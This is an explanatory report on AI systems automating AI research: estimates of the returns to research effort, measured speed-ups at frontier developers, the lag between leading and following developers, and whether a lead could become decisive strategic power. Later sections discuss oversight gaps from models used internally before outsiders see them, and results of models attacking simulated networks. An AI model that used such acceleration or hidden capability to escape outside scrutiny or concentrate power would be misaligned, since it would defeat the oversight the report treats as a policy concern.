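# How AI that speeds up AI research could shift power between states and companies

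## How AI speeds up its own development

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering work that people used to do. The automation can be slight, as when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, or complete, as it would be if a system designed and trained its own successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This was a thought experiment for decades. By mid-2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and some research staff had stopped writing code.

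States and companies care about this because faster AI research can bring power. A developer whose research moves faster than its rivals' may pull ahead of them, and a government may be negotiating with a company or another state whose position improves the longer the talks last. The leader may also gain more influence over which questions about AI get attention. The size of these effects depends on how large the speed-up is and how soon others get it too.

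### Who does which part of the work

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, keep the machines running and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which idea to pursue next. This division comes from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It describes how much of the company's own work those models had taken over.

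Within AI research, running an experiment that somebody else designed is much easier to hand over to AI than choosing what to try. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It arranges the tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Toner, Beers and colleagues knew of standardised tests of AI ability for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two.

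The simplest stage of automation is assistance, in which people do the work and AI speeds up parts of it. For example, a chatbot drafts a function and an engineer pastes it in. Under automation with human direction, AI systems do the engineering and run the experiments, while people set the goals and judge the results. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems also choose the goals and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

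In about two years, the leading companies have gone from using AI as an assistant to having it do much of their coding, and a growing part of their experiments, under human direction. None has reached recursive self-improvement. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

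### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems could do all AI research. The developer runs a great many copies on its chips, and the copies find a way to get the same performance from less computation, or better performance from the same amount. The same chips can then run more copies of the next generation of models, or more capable ones. Those copies look for the next improvement, and the cycle repeats.

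AI could supply far more research labor than a developer's human staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens per research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten, whereas a frontier developer employs a few thousand researchers. This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also ignores differences in ability, and a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

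Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because improvements to it feed back into AI research fastest. A better model can be used for research almost immediately, but factories have to make a better chip before anyone can use it.

Whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends on whether the research staff grows faster than discoveries get harder. Economists of innovation have a standard way to write this. Let $A$ be the quality of the software and $L$ the amount of research labour. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to

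$$L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps. It is 1 if twice the researchers make twice the progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so that each further one per cent improvement in the software takes more labour than the last. With human researchers, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire, and $\beta$ keeps slowing growth. Under full automation, $L$ grows in step with $A$, because better software means more or better automated researchers. Substituting $A$ for $L$ makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

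A rough way to read $r$ is as the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. In a fully automated company every doubling of software quality doubles the labour. If that labour then yields more than one further doubling, progress accelerates. If it yields less than one, progress fades. (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$, which is a different number but crosses 1 at exactly the same point.)

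Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the doubling time shrinks from there at this rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of present-day progress would take about five weeks.

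Under the same arithmetic, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit in before about month 19. Nobody thinks that will happen, so the model must break down by then, and the tenfold figure is worryingly close to that point. Even reaching tenfold would require software several hundred times as efficient on the same chips.

The data behind the estimates are also weak, as Chan and colleagues make plain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers. They measured quality by the efficiency of training, although the efficiency of running a finished model is a better guide to how many automated researchers a company could field. The most serious problem is that their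 data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, and a method that cannot separate the two will overstate how much the researchers contributed. The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks like a result of this problem, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas Ord, following the usual economics, treats 1 as the upper limit.

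There are also errors in the other direction, because most estimates leave out the large improvements made after a model's main training run. Overall, $r$ seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

### What slows the loop

Diminishing returns are the only friction that $r$ accounts for. Experiments also need compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), and the evidence is mixed on whether a compute shortage would stop the loop. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In coding and mathematics, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This is harder in biology, where the check may be a slow and noisy laboratory experiment.

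The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much it can speed up research, according to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes 90% of the work in a 100-day project instantaneous and leaves the other 10% as slow as before, the project takes 10 days. That tenfold speed-up is the most that automating 90% of the work can achieve. If AI makes the 90% only ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about a fivefold speed-up. Automating 99% of the work raises the maximum to a hundredfold. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence of what will happen once AI can do them.

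At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck as Claude produces more of it, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

For the same reason, research does not speed up as much as researchers do. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent thought AI had raised their output about fourfold (the company suspects the truth was lower), but their experiments still had to wait for the same chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of research this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The AI safety group Redwood Research was sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that people working five times as fast would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so it remains very uncertain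 how much faster researchers speed up research.

Long training runs may matter most. A frontier run can take three months or more, and Ord's analysis centers on this sort of delay. He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. In an old toy model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. Each doubling makes researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This result depends entirely on the shrinking delay. Ord proves that if every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each trip adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential for as long as each trip brings a bigger proportional gain than the last.

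This makes the 17-month calculation less alarming but does not remove the risk. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would go through phases. It would start at its human-driven rate, speed up as AI shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once the delays can shrink no further, and flatten near some ceiling. The ceiling could be the limit of current chips or training methods, far below perfect intelligence. Developers can also shorten the time between generations by training a finished model further instead of starting from scratch. There is no good public data on how far that can go, and Ord suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their generation times.

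Experts who accept all of these frictions still disagree about where they lead. Toner and colleagues found that some participants at the 2025 workshop expected each round of automation to speed up the next until AI far outstripped people. Others expected the process to peter out because the improvements would become too small to sustain another round. In a third scenario, based on Amdahl's law, the tasks that haven't been automated limit the speed of progress. In a fourth, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

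The participants agreed that companies were already using AI to speed up their research and that an explosion was possible enough to prepare for, but they could not find a test that would show beforehand which camp was right. If someone who expects slow progress points to models fumbling with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress will answer that the tools are clumsy and that the fumbling will vanish when the tools improve. Both views are reasonable, and people could keep holding either one despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

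### How much of the work AI does

Much of that evidence has appeared since the workshop. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

Anthropic uses the same exercise to test how well each new model runs experiments. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and real training runs have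 not become 52 times faster. The comparisons between models and with a skilled person are more reliable than the figure itself.

The evidence on how well AI chooses what to try next is thinner and easy to misread. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the staff had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On a check sample of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. The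 rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models improved, but it does not show that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

In March 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, Claude did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level. By August the figure was 26%. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, presents such figures alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides up its compute. People still set the goals, so the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reasonably puts "leads" in quotation marks.

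OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. By mid-August 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the compute available to run them, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by phase of research. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

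Outside tests show the same trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Anthropic reports that the time horizon of Claude models rose from about an hour and a half in March 2025 to 12 hours a year later. Across models, it doubled roughly every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Ord cautions that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, and that a system could have that and still lack creativity.

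Models did worse on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In April 2026, however, Anthropic published a strong result on work that also seems to require judgement. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The results probably differ because the agents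 could use experiments to get feedback on a question people had already posed, while designing a useful evaluation requires finding a good question. If so, the human part of the work is shrinking towards choosing the questions, which people still do.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

None of these figures measures acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without the automation. A company can merge eight times as much code without improving its AI any faster. The most serious attempt to measure acceleration itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

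METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of a composite index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If 80% of the extra speed is due to AI, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 divided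 by 1.2, or about 1.7.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

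The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to 2. Its policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

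The evidence for a speed-up is weaker across the industry as a whole. As of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up in its public index of model capabilities. METR's own estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It is also possible that Anthropic really has sped up more than the rest. METR also had internal scores for unreleased models, which no public index can include. A speed-up of somewhat under twofold at one leading developer, and a smaller one elsewhere, fits all of these results better than either no speed-up or an explosive one.

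Doubling the pace of AI progress would not by itself show that the acceleration can sustain itself. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and training compute stopped growing. That is a much harder test than doubling the pace while both are still growing. Chan and colleagues draw on this work to conclude that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion in AI progress, but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

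Fast progress in AI research may also take a while to spread to other fields. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought it obvious that a system able to do the work of an AI laboratory could soon do almost anything else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, and long rounds of trial and error where experiments involve cells or factories. If the second group is right, a company could automate its laboratory almost completely well before the results changed much outside it. Governments could use that time to respond, provided they could tell that it had begun.

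## When a lead in AI grows and when it shrinks

People measure a lead in AI in two ways. The calendar lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities at the same moment. A follower four months behind lacks whatever the leader achieved in the last four months, so at a steady pace, the same lag always means about the same gap. When the pace changes, so does the gap that a given lag represents. If progress speeds up, a follower can fall much further behind in capability while still being four months behind.

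### Four months at different speeds

When a follower is four months behind the leader at today's pace, the capability gap between them is four months of progress. If the leader moves ten times faster and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to forty months of progress at today's pace. If copying cuts the lag to one month, the gap is ten months of progress at today's pace. If progress reaches a limit, the follower gets there four months after the leader and the gap closes.

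Until progress reaches the ceiling, the gap in capability equals the leader's pace multiplied by the follower's lag. If the leader sped up tenfold, a follower four months behind would have to cut its lag to about 12 days to keep the gap from growing, and a frontier training run can take much longer than that. Smaller accelerations also widen the gap. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to. If so, a rival that has stayed four months behind is now behind by as much progress as Anthropic used to make in eight months.

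Assuming a constant lag is generous to the follower, because it means the follower also speeds up tenfold four months after the leader. If the follower did not speed up, then after a year it would be behind by 112 months (more than nine years) of progress at today's pace.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the forward-looking gap, which is the calendar lag as defined here, from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because estimating the forward-looking one requires a forecast.

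Suppose the leader, now four months ahead, sped up tenfold overnight while the follower kept today's pace. The backward-looking figure would stay at four months for the next four months, because the follower would still be reaching levels the leader passed before the speed-up. Over the same period, the capability gap would grow from four months of progress at today's pace to forty months. A stable published lag is therefore poor evidence that nobody has started to pull away.

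### How capabilities spread

How long the lag lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from the leader to others. Capabilities spread through publication, open-weight models, staff moves, distillation, theft and independent discovery. Research automation affects each of these channels differently.

Publication gives followers ideas they would otherwise have to find themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. AI agents that can turn a paper into working code should shorten that delay. But they also make publishing more helpful to followers, which gives leaders a stronger reason for redactions like Anthropic's. Even a follower who understands a new idea immediately still has to train a model with it, and the leader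 keeps making progress during that time. Publication will probably matter less as automation advances.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and run it. This spreads a finished capability in both directions between leader and follower. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Automation makes such a download more valuable, because a model that can do research also supplies research labour. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, was level with Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of writing fast low-level code for AI chips, which helps researchers run experiments more quickly. Capabilities spread this way only while developers choose to release their weights, and some change their minds.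 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later backed away from the strategy.

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. If AI agents run most of the experiments, fewer people will have this knowledge to take to another employer. But each remaining person may oversee more of the work, so a single departure could give away more. Higher pay already attracts researchers to the leading developers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.

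Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation now usually means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. This needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though not ten times less. How well the weaker model performs depends heavily on its size. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

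A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Either way, rivals must be able to query a model to distill it. While companies sell their best models, each improvement gives rivals better material to train on. That stops if companies keep their best models for their own research.

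Theft doesn't require such access, and automating AI research makes it far more rewarding. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher gives the thief as large a research staff as their chips can run, rather than just a product such as a chatbot. Stolen weights also become outdated faster. If progress were ten times as fast as today, weights stolen four months ago would be behind by what now takes forty months, unless the thief had enough compute to keep improving them. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility.

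The last channel is independent discovery, which becomes easier once someone has shown that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Automated researchers would speed up the search for every developer that has them, but developers with more compute could run more of them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI expects that running more of the best AI researchers could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stays fixed.

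The leader can slow the spread of its advances by not publishing its research, keeping its weights private and withholding its best models from customers. Rivals could still steal its work or make the same discoveries independently, and it cannot stop its staff from leaving. Automation therefore gives a leader that wants secrecy more control than it has now over how quickly rivals catch up, but it loses the revenue from models it doesn't sell.

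### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the number of months an 8-point gap represents depends on which frontier models one compares.

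Newer figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, and from two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the results. All the open-weight models named in the table are Chinese.

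| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and leading models, overall | about 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and US frontier, overall | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
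| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US frontier, overall | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The autumn tests in the lower rows each cover one skill, so they do not continue the overall series or show that the overall lag is widening. AISI's earlier evaluations found a longer lag, of 6 to 10 months, so by its measure the followers had gained ground. A lag of roughly four to eight months fits most of these measurements, but they do not show whether automation has changed it.

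How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it beat them at front-end coding, after US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI it was about five months behind, although that score was preliminary. The forward-looking estimate was a lag of nearly nine months, because Moonshot was expected to need until about late December 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

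Harder tests showed a larger gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while those American models did so in 20 cases on average.

Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests that public scores understate how far behind the followers are.

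A change of test can make a shrinking lead look like a growing one. In early October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Later that month, Artificial Analysis made its index harder and added more private tests. The AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that by early December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index and ranked twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the harder tests revealed a gap that older ones had missed, and suspects that self-improvement at American companies is one cause. The drop in rank is not evidence for self-improvement, since the Kimi model had not changed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions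 are under threat as models may fall behind*, points instead to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, and says the lag could reach nine months.

### What outsiders cannot see

These figures all compare models that outsiders can test, but companies use their best models internally first. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The real lag is therefore the visible lag, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower does. For example, if the visible lag is four months and the leader holds its model back for six weeks and the follower for two, then the real lag is about five months.

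Faster AI research also widens this hidden part of a lead. At ten times today's pace, a six-week delay would put the models a company's staff use more than a year of today's progress ahead of those its customers, rivals and regulators have seen. The company would also have more reason to delay a release, because chips serving customers can't be used for research. IFP warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in the leading company, or give it large advantages in cyber operations and persuasion. Chan and colleagues add that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, and existing reporting rules either miss internal use or don't specify what a company must report.

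Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake and imagine a secret breakthrough behind every worried remark from a laboratory. Interviewed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, doubts that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are seeing something specific that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence does. But he says he lacks full information, and suggests that an early sign might appear in the internal measures of separate teams, such as how much compute each new training method saves. These measures could jump before the performance of any finished model did.

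Only the companies have such measures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. A government that follows only public rankings could miss a growing lead for months.

### Whether acceleration favours the leader

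The argument that AI-accelerated research widens a lead has four premises. The leader can automate more of its research than followers can; this speeds up the leader more; advances spread to followers too slowly to make up the difference; and the acceleration lasts long enough for the gap to grow large. Segal concludes in *The AI Balance of Power* that "middle powers", the countries behind the United States and China, will never catch up if frontier development keeps demanding enormous resources and AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

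The leader has better models and usually more chips, so it should be able to automate more of its research. But its advantage is smaller than it looks as long as it sells those models, because followers can use them in their own research. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists this help among the American sources of Chinese capability, alongside distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Withholding the best models would remove much of that help, though followers could still use open-weight models.

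It is less certain whether automation speeds up the leader more, because the bottlenecks described earlier, such as slow experiments and long training runs, apply to everyone. If they limit the speed-up to threefold, a follower who reaches the same speed four months later would be at most twelve months of today's progress behind, which is still a serious gap. The leader also keeps an advantage because its larger supply of chips lets it run more experiments at once.

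Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can see which directions have worked at the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. On the ECI, scaling01 found the opposite, with Anthropic improving by about 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, against 16 for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, and 14 for Moonshot. The ECI is probably the better guide because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but these trends are based on few models and don't separate the effect of automation from that of chips or copying.

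How much a lead shrinks when the leader slows down should also depend on how heavily followers rely on copying. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between two common claims, that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down and that Chinese progress comes from imitating American models. A follower that mostly copies would close most of the gap and then slow down too, because it would have less to copy, while one that relies on its own talent, data and chips could overtake the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the important question is how large the gap would be under a slowdown, which can't be determined from the current lag.

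The premise about duration is the hardest to defend, because estimates of returns to research effort are too weak to rule out the speed-up fading early. If progress runs into a limit set by current chips or methods, followers will reach the same limit and the gap will close. The leader would still have been ahead for those months, but whether it could use them to do something its rivals could not later undo depends on much more than the size of the gap.

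## Whether an AI lead can become decisive power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to describe technology and other strengths great enough to let an actor dominate the world. Later writers have proposed both stricter and looser definitions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires the holder to be able to get its way through every kind of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires only that the holder be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its own work continues, and plausibly be willing to do so. This looser definition is easier to apply, and stopping a rival's research takes less power than governing the rival.

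*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback makes an early economic lead grow until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. Even a small lead can be decisive if feedback keeps it growing, whereas an ordinary first-mover lead, however large, shrinks once the head start is over. A decisive economic advantage does not guarantee power over a rival, since a country could be many times richer than another and still be unable to disarm it.

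The claim that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage became prominent in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. The argument needs four premises:

1. The capability gap between the leader and its rivals becomes large.
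2. The leader turns better software into military or economic strength.
3. Rivals cannot respond in time.
4. The leader can use its advantage, and will.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it held, would give the conclusion a chance of only 24%.

### How large a lead would be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage through gradual progress, without a sudden jump in capability. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing at once.

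His argument starts from military history. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it moves 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

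Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others have published, so the one with the most secrets leads. Leaks and spying could narrow the lead, but they depend on people and institutions, and he did not expect them to speed up tenfold along with the research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to gain a decisive advantage.

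The argument has a flaw, which he noticed a few months later. It treats a lead in capability, here the number of secret ideas, as if it were a lead in time. Published research speeds up every project, so if it drives most of the progress, the leader can gain more secret ideas even as the time others need to catch up shrinks. A project that makes only a small part of the world's progress would therefore struggle to keep a lead of three years, or even four months, as the rest of the world sped up. He still believed that such a lead would be enough if someone could keep it.

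By that yardstick, today's lag of four to eight months would match 30 years of industrial-age progress only if technology in general were moving 45 to 90 times as fast as it did then, which it is not. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled concerns AI models, and is little evidence of how fast anyone can improve ships or missiles.

Nuclear weapons also undermine the historical rule. The strongest country of 2026 could not safely conquer the world of 1996, because the arsenals of 1996 could still destroy its cities. A 30-year technological lead was probably a far greater military advantage in 1910 than it is now.

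*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether reaching a certain level of AI would be enough to give the leader decisive power. People who favour racing seem to assume it would, even against a rival just one level below. That could be true if the level unlocked a particular weapon. But the leader may instead need to be several levels ahead. A rival could then erase the advantage by stealing the leader's model weights, provided it had the skill to use and improve them.

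### Turning software into strength

Cyber operations fit the argument best. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. A better model can start looking for flaws in a rival's systems as soon as its training ends. Even a modest lag can make a big difference, as it did for Kimi K3 in the British and American cyber tests described earlier.

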